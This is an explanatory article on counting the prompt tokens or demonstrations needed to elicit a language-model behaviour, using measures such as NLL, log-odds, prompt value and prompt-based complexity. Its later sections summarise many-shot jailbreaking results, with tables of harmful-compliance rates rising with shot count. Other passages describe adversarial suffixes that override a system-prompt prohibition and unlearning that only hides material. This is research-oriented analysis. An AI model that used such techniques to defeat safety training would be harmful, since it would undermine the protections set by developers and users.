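# Counting the prompt tokens or demonstrations needed to elicit a model behaviour

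## What is counted and what the count is meant to measure

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and produces a continuation of it, the response. Most models have a usual way of responding. A chat model asked why the sea is salty, for example, will normally answer in a few paragraphs of prose. But it will answer in rhyme if the prompt contains enough of the right material, such as an instruction to rhyme or a series of earlier questions with rhyming answers. Several groups of researchers have counted how much material such a change takes, and some of them treat the count as a measure of how far the new behaviour is from the usual one.

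### Tokens and the probability of a response

Models read and write text in tokens, which are chunks such as a short word, a piece of a longer word or a punctuation mark. A model's vocabulary is its fixed list of possible tokens, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. Vocabularies differ between models, so the same sentence can be nine tokens in one model and eleven in another.

The context window is the number of tokens a model can process at once. At the start of 2023 it was around 4,000 tokens, about the length of a long essay, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), and by April 2024 some models had windows of 1,000,000 tokens or more. A count can't exceed what fits in the window, so if only 100 demonstrations fit, an experiment can't show that a behaviour needs 500.

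A model computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next, given the tokens so far. To write a response, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It can pick at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different responses. It can also always pick the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding and produces the same response every time.

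The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it. Suppose a three-token response has token probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The response then has probability 1/64. Products like this become unmanageably small for longer texts, so researchers work with the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to a stated response:

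NLL(response) = −log p(token 1) − log p(token 2) − … − log p(last token)

With base-two logarithms, the unit is the bit, and the example comes to 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and the same response comes to 4.16 nats. Dividing by 0.693, the natural logarithm of two, converts nats to bits. A lower NLL means a more likely response. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) takes a further interpretation from information theory, in which the NLL is the length of the message one person would have to send another to convey the response, if both had the model and used its predictions as their code.

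### From responses to behaviours

A behaviour such as answering in rhyme covers an enormous number of possible responses, and its probability is the sum of theirs. Any one rhyming answer of sixty tokens may well have an NLL above 60 bits even if one in every 1,000 responses rhymes.

Experimenters cannot add up all those texts, so they usually estimate the rate by running the model many times and counting. *How to train your model organism* (2026), a paper on models that researchers train to show some behaviour so that they can study it, defines the target-behaviour rate formally. It is the average score over prompts drawn from a stated collection, where a response scores 1 if it belongs to the set of outputs that realise the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Experimenters therefore have to choose the collection of prompts and decide borderline cases, such as whether a half-rhyme counts. The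 paper adds that a high rate is not enough, because the model may produce the behaviour whatever the input, and proposes also measuring the rate on prompts without the feature that is supposed to trigger the behaviour.

For prompts, the matching comparison is with the default behaviour, which is what the model does when nobody has added anything to the prompt to change it. The experimenter wants to measure how much prompting it takes to elicit the target behaviour. Here prose is the default and rhyme is the target.

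If a model rhymes by default in one response out of 1,000, the probability of the target behaviour is 0.001. The odds are the probability that the behaviour occurs divided by the probability that it doesn't, or 1 to 999. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which in base two is −9.96, or about minus 10 bits. Each added bit doubles the odds, so adding ten bits brings them to roughly 1 to 1, and the model then rhymes about half the time.

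| Rate of the target behaviour | Odds | Log-odds (bits) | Minus log₂ of the rate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 999 | −9.96 | 9.97 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 to 99 | −6.63 | 6.64 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 to 9 | −3.17 | 3.32 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 in 10 | 9 to 1 | +3.17 | 0.15 |
| 999 in 1,000 | 999 to 1 | +9.96 | 0.001 |

The last column is the NLL one would get if the behaviour were a single response. For rare behaviours, it is approximately the negative of the log-odds. The two measures diverge when the behaviour is common. Going from 9 in 10 to 999 in 1,000 adds almost seven bits to the log-odds but takes only 0.15 bits off the NLL. Charts of NLL and log-odds can therefore make the same experiment look quite different.

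Rare behaviours are also hard to measure by counting. If rhyme appears once in 1,000 trials, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180, or from about −15 to −7.5 bits. Some experimenters avoid this problem by choosing behaviours that show in a single token. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, ask a model whether a statement is something it would say, and read the probability of the target from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". This method is precise and takes little compute, but it measures only the model's one-word answers about itself.

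### The threshold count

The threshold count is the smallest number n of added demonstrations or tokens for which r(n), the rate of the target behaviour, is at least a stated rate θ.

The count depends heavily on the stated rate. Bigelow and colleagues use one half, the point at which log-odds pass zero and the target overtakes the default, and they write the count at that point as N*. An experimenter who requires 99 per cent needs another 6.6 bits and will report a larger count for the same model and behaviour. The definition also does not guarantee that the rate stays above θ after reaching it. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, found that with some models the effect did not grow steadily as they added text to the prompt.

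### Shots, suffix tokens and steering prompts

The first unit counted is the demonstration, or shot, which is a worked example of the target behaviour placed in the prompt. To elicit rhyme, for example, the experimenter writes questions with rhyming answers and puts the real question at the end. The threshold count is the number of question-answer pairs needed before, say, half of the final answers rhyme. Shots work through in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task or style from the prompt with no further training or change to its parameters.

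The harmless targets that Bigelow and colleagues tested include a persona interested in music. Each shot is a question about a statement, followed by the "Yes" or "No" that fits the persona. "Yes" fits half of the statements and "No" fits the other half, so a model that always answered "Yes" would be right only half the time. They chose behaviours that they expected a capable model to show almost without fail by 128 shots, the most they used.

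Other researchers count the tokens of an adversarial suffix, a string that an automated search finds and the experimenter appends to a request to change the response. The string need not make sense to a reader. For rhyme, the count would be the length of the shortest string that makes the model answer a plain question in verse. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, asked Llama-2-7B-chat, an openly available chat model, for a famous quote. Their search found two tokens that made it reply with one particular sixteen-word quotation about imperfection and beauty. Their test uses greedy decoding and requires an exact match, so a given string either always works or always fails. A search can miss a shorter string, so the length it finds is an upper limit on the true minimum.

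The steering prompt is the most familiar of these inputs. It is ordinary text, such as an instruction or a persona description, that moves the model to the target behaviour. "Answer every question in rhyming couplets" is a steering prompt of roughly ten tokens. Researchers can count tokens or, as Miehling and colleagues do, sentences. They put statements into the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) as principles for the model to follow, and call the number of statements the steering budget. For example, to make a model more conscientious, they add statements about keeping organised and doing a thorough job, then ask whether it would say that it takes a haphazard approach to tasks.

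They also measure each model with no statements added. This is necessary because the models, all from 2024 or earlier, started with very different scores on the same trait. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, was already almost at one end of the scale for openness, so further statements in that direction could barely change its score. A low count for such a model would mostly reflect its starting score.

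### Input length as a distance

The idea behind these counts is that the more input a behaviour needs before it appears, the more information separates it from the default. The model that rhymes once in 1,000 responses is about ten bits short of rhyming half the time. If every shot added exactly one bit to the log-odds, ten shots would close the gap, and a behaviour that needed twenty would be twice as far away. Real shots add varying amounts, and a length in tokens is not yet an amount of information, but this picture is easy to grasp and explains much of the interest in counting.

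*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) proposes using the number of trained vectors in a soft prompt, which are fed to the model in place of word tokens, as a proxy for the amount of information needed to reach a given behaviour. Earlier work had noticed that larger models tended to need fewer of these vectors to take on a task. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) extends the reasoning beyond prompts and defines the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that achieves a target performance on it.

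Counting appeals most to people who want to know how deeply training has fixed a behaviour. Developers first train a model on a large amount of text, then train it further to make it helpful and to stop it doing certain things. Ordinary testing afterwards shows mostly the model's default behaviour. Two models that never rhymed in 1,000 trials look the same, even if one would start after two demonstrations and the other only after two hundred. Donoway and colleagues raise the same problem for fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples. A hidden capability can be indistinguishable from a missing one if testers see only the model's current behaviour. The difference matters in practice because a hidden capability may need very little data to bring out, whereas a missing one has to be taught.

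The quotation experiment shows what a count can add to a plain request. Schwarzschild and colleagues put an instruction in the system prompt telling the model not to give famous quotes. A plain request then failed, and a tester who stopped there would have concluded that the model could not be made to produce the quotation. When they ran the search again with the instruction in place, it elicited the same quotation with nearly the same number of tokens as before. Ideally the count should stay about the same, since the instruction changed the model's default behaviour but nothing inside the model.

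They found something similar when they changed the model itself. They trained a small model, Phi-1.5, on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and then trained it to forget 5 per cent of them. After 16 steps of this second training, the model could not reproduce any of those answers exactly when asked the questions. For a considerable share of the answers, the search could still find a prompt that was shorter than the answer and made the model produce it word for word. They interpret this as evidence that the training hid the material more than it removed it. Anthropic reports a related result for many-shot jailbreaking, which uses very many demonstrations to override a model's safety training. Fine-tuning the model to refuse such prompts only raised the number of demonstrations needed.

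Shots, suffix tokens and the words of a steering prompt are different units, with no fixed conversion rate between them. Counts in different units may even rank two behaviours differently by how far each is from the default. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) value a written description by the number of demonstrations it can replace. They found that language models answering without intermediate reasoning benefited far less from a highly specific description than an ideal statistical predictor would.

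## Converting a prompt's length into bits

Bits could serve as a common unit for shots, suffix tokens and written instructions, but there are several ways to convert text into bits, and their results can differ widely. For example, in a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token instruction might raise the rate of rhyming answers from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. One method gives 312 bits for this instruction, and another gives 9.

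| Quantity | Formula | The rhyming instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | k log₂ V, for k tokens from a vocabulary of size V | 312 bits |
| Surprisal | −log₂ P(prompt) under a reference model | 80 bits, if the model gives each token a probability of 1/16 |
| Selection information | log₂(1/f), where f is the fraction of reference prompts that work | 12 bits, if 1 in 4,096 works |
| Prompt value | log₂ [P(output given prompt) / P(output)] | 9 bits |

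The 1/16 and the 1 in 4,096 are made up for illustration. The other two results follow from the figures in the example.

### Capacity and surprisal

Capacity is the most information that a text of a given length can carry. A vocabulary of V tokens allows V^k strings of k tokens, so picking out one takes k log₂ V bits. For a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 15.6 bits a token, or 312 bits for 20 tokens. An instruction to rhyme, a line from a railway timetable and a string chosen by rolling dice all have the same capacity if they have the same number of tokens. Multiplying by log₂ V corrects for differences in vocabulary size between models, but otherwise capacity is the token count in another unit.

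Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, calls the token count "a misleading program length" because, with a vocabulary of about 100,000, every token would count for 17 bits, although some tokens are far more predictable than others. He instead measures a prompt's length by its surprisal, which is the prompt's negative log-likelihood (NLL) in bits.

After "Answer every question in rhyming", the word "couplets" is easy to guess, so it adds few bits, while a rarer word in the same place would add more.

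Ordinary prose usually has a surprisal well below its capacity, but the surprisal of gibberish can exceed it. Tokens picked uniformly at random have an average surprisal of at least 15.6 bits each under any model, because no model can predict them better than by treating all tokens as equally likely. A ten-token suffix that reads like noise may therefore have a surprisal of around 150 bits, nearly twice that of the 20-token instruction in the table, even though it has half as many tokens.

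Surprisal depends on the reference model and the text before the prompt, so a figure in bits means little unless the experimenter states both. The same method can count the bits in everything a user writes over several turns, which is the idea behind a measure called conversational complexity.

### Selection information and prompt value

Surprisal measures the information in a prompt's exact wording, but much of that wording usually doesn't matter. "Reply in verse" and "Make it rhyme" may work equally well. Selection information instead measures how rare working prompts are, regardless of their wording. To calculate it, the experimenter fixes a collection of reference prompts, finds the fraction f that elicit the behaviour, and takes log₂(1/f). If 1 in 4,096 works, knowing that a prompt works narrows the collection by a factor of 2^12, which is 12 bits.

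1/f is also the average number of prompts someone would have to draw at random before finding one that works. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) uses the same relationship in its theory of search, where a solver that guesses programs at random is slowed down by the inverse of the probability of guessing the right one.

How meaningful the result is depends on the collection of prompts. Few random token strings will make a model rhyme, whereas half of the requests on a poetry site might. A single working prompt sets an upper limit on the selection information. If the collection is all strings of k tokens, f is at least 1/V^k, so the selection information cannot exceed the capacity. If the prompts come from a reference model's own output, f is at least the probability of the working prompt, so the selection information cannot exceed that prompt's surprisal. The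 true figure may be far lower in both cases. The number of trials needed to measure it directly grows quickly, from several thousand per success at 12 bits to about a trillion at 40 bits.

Prompt value measures only the change in the output and excludes the prompt's own probability. The rate of rhyming rises by a factor of 500, which is log₂ 500 ≈ 8.97 bits. The log-odds rise by about one bit more because they also reflect the fall in non-rhyming answers.

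A probability cannot exceed 1, so if a behaviour occurs once in 1,000 responses by default, no prompt of any length can have a value above 9.97 bits for it. At least 302 of the 312 bits of capacity in the 20-token instruction therefore do nothing to make the model rhyme. They may determine what the poem is about, or they may have no effect.

Value can also be much larger than capacity. In *The Value of a Prompt*, Pass (2026) describes a one-token trigger that raises the log-probability of a long output by hundreds of bits. Pass compares it to a short key that unlocks a long encrypted message. One token has a capacity of only about 16 bits, so the rest of the information must already be in the model.

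Prompt value can exceed the information in the prompt because it compares the prompt with no prompt at all. Suppose the baseline were instead the output's average probability over all 50,000 one-token prompts, including the trigger. That average would be at least 1/50,000 of the output's probability after the trigger, so the value could not exceed 15.6 bits. An empty-prompt baseline sets no such limit. A large prompt value therefore shows that the prompt made a big difference to the output, even though the prompt itself may carry very little information.

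### Why most long outputs have no short prompt

Capacity does give a firm limit when decoding is deterministic, because each prompt then leads to exactly one output. The V^k prompts of k tokens can therefore reach at most V^k of the V^n possible outputs of n tokens, which is a share of V^(k−n). With a vocabulary of V = 50,000 tokens and 20-token prompts, that is at most 1 in 50,000 of the 21-token outputs and about 1 in 10^47 of the 30-token outputs. Including shorter prompts barely changes these limits.

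Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, extend the argument to soft prompts, which are harder to count because they are vectors of real numbers. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, computes with limited precision, so it cannot distinguish very similar vectors. If each vector has d coordinates between −r and r, and the model cannot distinguish differences smaller than ε, then m vectors can lead to at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) outputs. Dividing the logarithm of that number by log V gives the output length, in tokens, above which some outputs cannot be produced.

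The longest output that a prompt can produce grows in proportion to the prompt's length, and past a threshold the share of outputs that can be reached falls exponentially. In experiments by Meyer and colleagues, their upper bound was within a factor of ten of what models achieved. Experimenters can therefore measure how many input bits are needed per output bit.

Random sampling does little to get around the limit. If a model gives a whole response a probability above one half, each token must also have a probability above one half given the tokens before it. Greedy decoding would therefore pick each token and produce the same response. Meyer and colleagues conclude that if no prompt produces an output under greedy decoding, no prompt can give it a probability above one half under sampling.

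The counting argument above applies to outputs in general, and nearly all 30-token strings are nonsense that nobody would ask for. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000, so there are about a billion two-token strings, and they can elicit at most that many different replies to a fixed request. One of those replies is the sixteen-word quotation that Schwarzschild and colleagues elicited with two tokens. A famous quotation is much more likely to be among them than sixteen random words, because the model was trained on it. A behaviour is easier still to elicit, since the prompt only has to produce one of the many outputs that qualify, and the counting argument gives no minimum length for a prompt that makes a model rhyme.

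### Kolmogorov complexity with a language model as the machine

The classical measure of the information in a single text is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits because, by the counting argument above, there are only enough shorter programs to print a small fraction of the possible sequences.

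The choice of programming language changes a text's complexity by at most a constant, because a program in one language will run in another if one adds an interpreter, whose length does not depend on the text. However, no general procedure can compute the complexity. One can keep finding shorter programs for a text without ever being sure that the last is the shortest.

*Prompting Complexity* (Cosma, 2026) replaces the computer with a language model and the program with a prompt. It measures the length of the shortest plausible, human-readable prompt that makes a fixed model produce a target text under deterministic decoding. It also defines a version for behaviours, which accepts any output that meets a specification. This version is close to a threshold count for steering prompts, whereas task complexity measures the length of an ordinary program.

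Changing the model can change Cosma's measure by any amount, since nothing serves as the interpreter. One model may produce a text from five words that another cannot produce from any prompt. Within a limited context window, one could in principle compute the measure by trying every prompt, but there are about 10^94 strings of 20 tokens. A faster method that always works is unlikely to exist. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether any prompt within a certain length makes a transformer answer every item of a task correctly under greedy decoding. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The prompt lengths found by searching will therefore mostly remain upper limits on the measure.

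Hernández-Orallo also treats the prompt as the program but measures it by surprisal. His complexity of a text s, given some context t, is

K(s given t) = the lowest surprisal, given t, of any prompt that makes the model output s

If the context is "1, 3, 5, 7, 9" and the model continues with the next odd numbers without any further prompt, that continuation has zero complexity. A list of English monarchs also has low complexity, because a few common words are enough to get the model to produce it.

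He then adds the logarithm of the number of tokens the model processes and generates to reach its answer. This follows Leonid Levin, who in 1973 combined a program's length with the logarithm of its running time. Levin's search method runs programs in parallel and gives shorter ones more time. It finds a solution in a number of steps of about 2^length × running time, and the base-two logarithm of that product is the length plus the logarithm of the running time.

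Hernández-Orallo used the result to grade the difficulty of series-continuation questions. The bits came from a reference model with 14 billion parameters, and twelve other models were tested on the questions. The rank correlation between a question's bits and the models' performance on it was −0.79. So one model's bits can predict fairly well which questions are hard for other models, even though no theorem relates the models.

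### Prompt value for a model that answers at once

Pass rejects the token count because a short hint can be decisive while a long prompt can be irrelevant or harmful. He wants a measure that compares how hard an output is to produce with and without the prompt. It should also let the model without the prompt make up for the missing hint by thinking longer, and count that extra thinking as part of the difficulty.

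Pass begins with a model that does not think before it answers. He treats the prompt as part of the machine, whereas Cosma treats it as the program. Pass's program is the sequence of random choices by which the software picks tokens. A single number between 0 and 1 can encode all of those choices. Each possible output corresponds to an interval of these numbers, and the interval's length is the output's probability. Each successive binary digit narrows the range in which the number can lie, and the output is settled once that range lies wholly inside one output's interval.

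An output with a probability of 1/8 takes three or four binary digits to settle. Pass shows that in general the number of digits is never below −log₂ P(output) and always less than 2 bits above it. This gives him a version of Kolmogorov complexity that one can calculate, and the value of a prompt is the amount by which the prompt reduces it:

value = −log₂ P(output) − [−log₂ P(output given prompt)] = log₂ [P(output given prompt) / P(output)]

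To compute the value for a particular text, the experimenter runs the text through the model with and without the prompt, then adds up the differences in log probability over all its tokens, including the one that ends the response. This requires no search over prompts. The value is negative if the prompt makes the text less likely.

*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) uses the same difference to estimate how much of a text comes from the person who prompted the model. It divides the difference by −log₂ P(output) to get that person's share. By that formula, the rhyming instruction contributes 8.97 of 9.97 bits, or 90 per cent.

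Xie and colleagues tested their score on paper abstracts, news articles, patent abstracts and poems. It was highest when the model had only polished a human text, lower when the model had written from a summary, and lowest when it had only a title or a subject. Three annotators also compared 1,500 pairs of texts, and the score agreed with human judgement on 95.93 per cent of the data. The pairs were fairly easy, though, because the researchers kept only those whose scores differed by more than 0.1.

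The division matters when outputs vary in length. The news articles averaged 533 words and the paper abstracts 134, but their summaries were similar in length, at 78 and 68 words. A summary can therefore account for a much smaller share of a news article than of an abstract. Dividing is reasonable for determining who wrote most of a text, but Pass's undivided version is better suited to measuring how much a prompt changes a model's behaviour.

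### Charging for thinking

Many newer models generate a long stretch of thinking text before they answer. Pass describes two difficulties this creates. First, the probability of an answer is an average over all the routes the thinking could take, and a few very lucky routes can dominate that average. Second, a hint may help the model reach the answer sooner without changing its final success rate, and a comparison of probabilities would miss this benefit.

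His solution is to let the model think once and keep the resulting text. He then considers cutting the thinking off after t tokens, for every possible t, and works out how likely the model would be to give the stated answer at that point. The cost of the answer along that route, in bits, is

the minimum over t of: −log₂ P(answer given the prompt and the first t thinking tokens) + log₂ κ(t)

where κ(t) is the price of producing an answer after t thinking tokens. Doubling the price adds one bit, and so does halving the probability of the answer. Pass repeats this over many routes and takes the median cost. The value of the prompt is the median cost without it minus the median cost with it.

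For simplicity, suppose we measure effort only by the number of thinking tokens. Without a hint, the model has an even chance of giving the right answer after 1,024 tokens, which comes to 1 bit for the chance plus 10 bits for the tokens, or 11 bits. With the hint, it has an even chance after 64 tokens, which comes to 1 + 6 = 7 bits. The hint is worth 4 bits, although the chance of success at these two token counts is the same.

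Bits of this kind translate directly into money or computing time. Suppose someone reruns the answer stage from the same piece of thinking until the stated answer appears. If each attempt costs the full 1,024 and has an even chance of success, the expected total cost is 2,048, or 2^11. With the hint it is 128, or 2^7. Pass proves in general that if a prompt is worth b bits, the median cost of reproducing the output without the prompt is 2^b times the median cost with it. Similarly, Achille and Soatto prove that the logarithm of the greatest speed-up a general-purpose solver can gain from its training data equals the information that the data share with the solution.

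Pass's more realistic scheme includes the prompt's length again, but gives it very little weight. He counts 1 unit for each token read and 32 for each token generated, because a model can read many tokens in parallel but has to generate them one at a time. Reading a 20-token prompt therefore adds less to the total than generating a single token.

His measure differs from the search time in Achille and Soatto's theory mainly because it uses the median. They divide a number of steps t by F(t), the probability of finding a correct answer within t steps, and choose the t that gives the lowest result. For example, a model might solve a problem in 10 steps on one run in 100 and need 10,000 steps on all the others. Stopping every run after 10 steps and starting again takes 1,000 steps on average, so their measure gives 1,000 steps, or 10.0 bits. His measure gives the median of 10,000 steps, or 13.3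 bits.

The search cost is the better measure for someone who can check answers and restart at will. But it can be very hard to estimate, because it may depend on successes so rare that an experimenter would need an enormous number of runs to see one. Pass prefers the median for this reason. He also shows that the two measures are closely related. When answers can be checked, adding a penalty for the rarity of a lucky route and choosing the best trade-off turns his measure into the logarithm of the search cost.

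### Twelve arithmetic problems

Pass tried the measure on twelve problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with worked solutions. The model was a small, 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained to reason. For each problem, the prompt under test was the first step of the worked solution. In one problem, someone sees 300 birds at a lake on the first day, twice as many on the second and 200 fewer than that on the third, and the model has to give the total, 1,300. The prompt was the sentence that calculates the second day's count, 600.

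He ran every problem 64 times with the step and 64 times without, and evaluated the measure at the median and at the 20th and 80th percentiles of cost. On six of the twelve problems, the step had a positive value at all three points. On the other six, its effect was harmful, negligible or mixed, in some cases helping at one end of the distribution and hurting at the other. A correct hint therefore may not be valuable, at least for this model.

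The six positive cases also show how much it matters to count the model's thinking in the score. When the model had to answer immediately, the hint (the correct first step) made the right answer less likely in five cases and only slightly more likely in the sixth. Under a score based on probability alone, such as the one Xie and colleagues use, the hint would have been rated harmful in those five cases. When the model could think first, it reached a high probability of the right answer sooner with the hint than without it.

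Pass then changed the accounting so that the model could reread its stored thinking, which counted as little computation, instead of generating it again at every attempt. In several cases the value of the hint dropped to nearly zero, which suggests that the hint had mostly saved the model time. In others much of the value remained, and the hint seems to have led the model to a better line of thought than it would have found by itself.

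The hint's position also mattered. Pass had placed it inside the model's thinking, as if the model had already written it. In a preliminary comparison, the same sentence in the user's message had much less effect on success. Two prompts with the same tokens, and hence the same capacity, can differ in value depending on where the tokens are placed.

Pass offers the experiment as an illustration, and twelve problems with one small model cannot support much more. The estimates are also rough. By his theorem, 64 runs on each side put both estimated medians between the true 30th and 70th percentiles with at least 97 per cent probability, but that is too few runs for the theorem to give any guarantee for a band from the 40th to the 60th percentile.

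### The choice of output

A prompt's value is always measured for a stated output, and Pass shows how easily a poor choice of output can inflate it. Suppose the output is a string of 20 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the prompt contains that string in a form that makes the model copy it. The model almost always produces the string with the prompt but has practically no chance of doing so without it. The prompt is then typically worth about 312 bits, nearly its full capacity, even though the string is useless.

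The same trick works when the output is useful. In Pass's example, a model proves a conjecture of Paul Erdős without any help. Someone then attaches a random string to the proof, defines the output as the proof plus the string, and supplies the string in the prompt. The formula attributes nearly all of the string's bits to the prompt, although the prompt contributes nothing to the mathematics. Pass does not regard this as a fault in the formula, because it correctly gives the bits needed to produce the stated text and the experimenter is responsible for stating the right text.

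An experimenter who measures behaviours faces a milder form of the problem. Suppose the instruction to rhyme also asks for a mention of herring. The instruction's value might be 40 bits for one particular poem about herring, with most of those bits due to the herring, but its value for the behaviour of rhyming is still about 9 bits if half the answers rhyme. Scoring a single sample response would greatly overstate how far the instruction moves the model towards rhyme.

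When an automatic check is available, Pass's remedy is to treat the check's verdict, rather than the text, as the output. The value of a prompt is then the logarithm of a ratio, the median effort needed to reach an accepted result without the prompt divided by the median effort with it. Filler in the text doesn't affect the verdict, so it adds nothing to the prompt's value. When no check exists, he suggests having another model reword the output before scoring it, in the hope that this removes the filler and keeps the substance. He leaves testing that idea to future work.

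## How the effect of demonstrations grows with their number

An experimenter can add demonstrations one at a time and measure the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a specified response after each. The shape of this curve determines how much the number of demonstrations needed changes with the model, the prompt or the required rate. The main evidence on the shape comes from Anthropic's study of many-shot jailbreaking, which elicits behaviours that developers train models to avoid.

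### From one demonstration to 256

The researchers ran most of the experiments on Claude 2.0 and some on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B. They left out Google's models because they could not get the token probabilities needed to calculate an NLL.

One set of questions contained requests, in four categories, that developers' usage policies forbid. Another contained yes/no questions about traits such as psychopathy and narcissism. The last contained 568 ordinary questions about topics such as cooking or guitars, and the target behaviour was to insult the person asking.

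The researchers measured the rate of the target behaviour by having Claude 2.0 classify the responses. It correctly classified about 98 per cent of 2,000 hand-labelled responses to forbidden requests. They also measured the NLL of answers chosen in advance, averaged over many final questions. The NLL can change long before the behaviour is common enough to appear in a sample.

Anthropic summarises the outcome for Claude 2.0 as no effect at 5 shots and a consistent effect at 256. That is a rough summary, because the count varied a good deal with the behaviour. Insults passed a rate of 50 per cent at around 8 shots, though they needed 256 to pass 90 per cent. On the psychopathy questions, about 128 shots were enough for all five models to give the target answer nearly every time. The forbidden requests took longer, as these percentages of harmful responses from Claude 2.0 show:

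| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

With a required rate of one half, the threshold count is between 64 and 128 for the deceptive and discriminatory categories and between 128 and 205 for regulated goods. The violent category never reaches that rate. With a required rate of 10 per cent, regulated goods have a lower threshold count than discrimination, reversing the order. The reversal may be chance, since the two rates at 32 shots differ by only a few responses, but the gap at 128 shots is too large to be chance. A ranking of behaviours by threshold count can therefore depend on the required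 rate the experimenter chooses.

The rates were still climbing at the longest prompts in this set, which were nearly 70,000 tokens. If those were the 205-shot prompts, each shot was about 340 tokens long. A yes/no question with a one-word answer is far shorter, so 128 shots of that kind contain much less text than 128 of these.

In the table's deceptive category, going from 16 to 32 shots added 1.85 bits to the log-odds, or about 0.12 bits per shot. Going from 128 to 205 added 1.34 bits, or 0.017 bits per shot. Each later shot added about a seventh as much, so assuming a constant number of bits per shot would be badly wrong here. The gain per doubling was much steadier, at roughly one to two bits.

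A separate group within the team repeated the experiment with its own code, using 200 harmful requests from the public HarmBench collection and GPT-4 as the judge. With 128 shots, Claude 2.0 complied with 31 per cent of the requests, compared with 2 per cent for the best method in HarmBench's published results on that model. This is good evidence that the effect does not depend on one team's questions or classifier, though both groups worked at the company that makes the model.

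### The power law

Plotted with logarithmic scales on both axes, the NLL curves come out close to straight lines once there are enough shots. Anthropic fits them with the formula

NLL(n) = C n^(−α) + K

where n is the number of shots. K is the floor, the NLL that would remain after unlimited demonstrations. C is the height of the curve above that floor at one shot, and α, the exponent, sets how quickly the remaining height shrinks. Each doubling of n multiplies it by 2^(−α). With α = 1 a doubling halves the gap to the floor, with α = 0.5 it takes off 29 per cent, and with α = 0.2 it takes off 13 per cent.

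When K is zero, taking logarithms gives log NLL = log C − α log n, a straight line with intercept log C and slope −α. A positive K makes the line bend and level off at the floor.

Anthropic describes the intercept as a measure of how likely the behaviour is with no demonstrations at all. Strictly, it describes the position at one shot, because n^(−α) is infinite when n is zero. An appendix to the paper proposes a modified law that avoids this:

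NLL(n) = C (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K

This law equals C + K with no shots and behaves like the ordinary law once n is well above the constant n_c. It fitted the psychopathy questions better at small n, although the researchers point out that this may be only because it has an extra parameter.

The researchers also found power laws when they tested the pretrained model from which Claude 2.0 was made, which had no safety training, on six ordinary question-answering datasets covering subjects such as trivia and logical reasoning. They take this as evidence that jailbreaking by demonstration works through general in-context learning. If so, developers may have trouble preventing it without also damaging the model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt.

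They also offer a simplified model of why a power law might arise. In this model, one component of the network averages a contribution from each shot, and everything after it depends on the demonstrations only through that average. As the number of shots, n, grows, the average settles towards a long-run value. Small deviations above and below that value cancel out in expectation, but their squares do not, and the expected square falls as 1/n. The gap between the success rate and its limit therefore shrinks as 1/n, a power law with an exponent of 1. The argument gives the same exponent for any network of this kind, so it cannot explain why measured exponents would differ between models.

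The law is an empirical fit. The researchers give no error bars, and they drew the prompts for different shot counts from largely the same question-answer pairs. This reduces noise but makes neighbouring points on a curve less independent than they look. Other formulas are possible, such as the Bayesian account in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026), where each demonstration adds evidence to the log-odds.

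K is hard to separate from α when the response is long. On Anthropic's plots for the forbidden requests, which run from 1 to 64 shots, the NLLs lie between roughly 400 and 560. A curve that falls from 560 to 400 over that range has an exponent of only 0.08 if K is zero. If K is 380, the gap between the curve and K shrinks from 180 to 20, and the exponent is 0.53. The two curves match at 1 and 64 shots, but by 1,024 shots the first has fallen to about 320 and the second to about 385.

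An NLL floor as high as 380 would not be surprising, because any particular wording of a long answer is improbable even if the model is certain to comply. For a one-word answer, the NLL can fall almost to zero.

### From the curve to a threshold count

To get a threshold count from the law, call the required NLL L* and solve for n:

n* = (C / (L* − K))^(1/α)

The formula has a solution only if L* is above K. Otherwise, no number of demonstrations is enough. The formula also assumes that more demonstrations never make the target less likely, which does not hold in every experiment.

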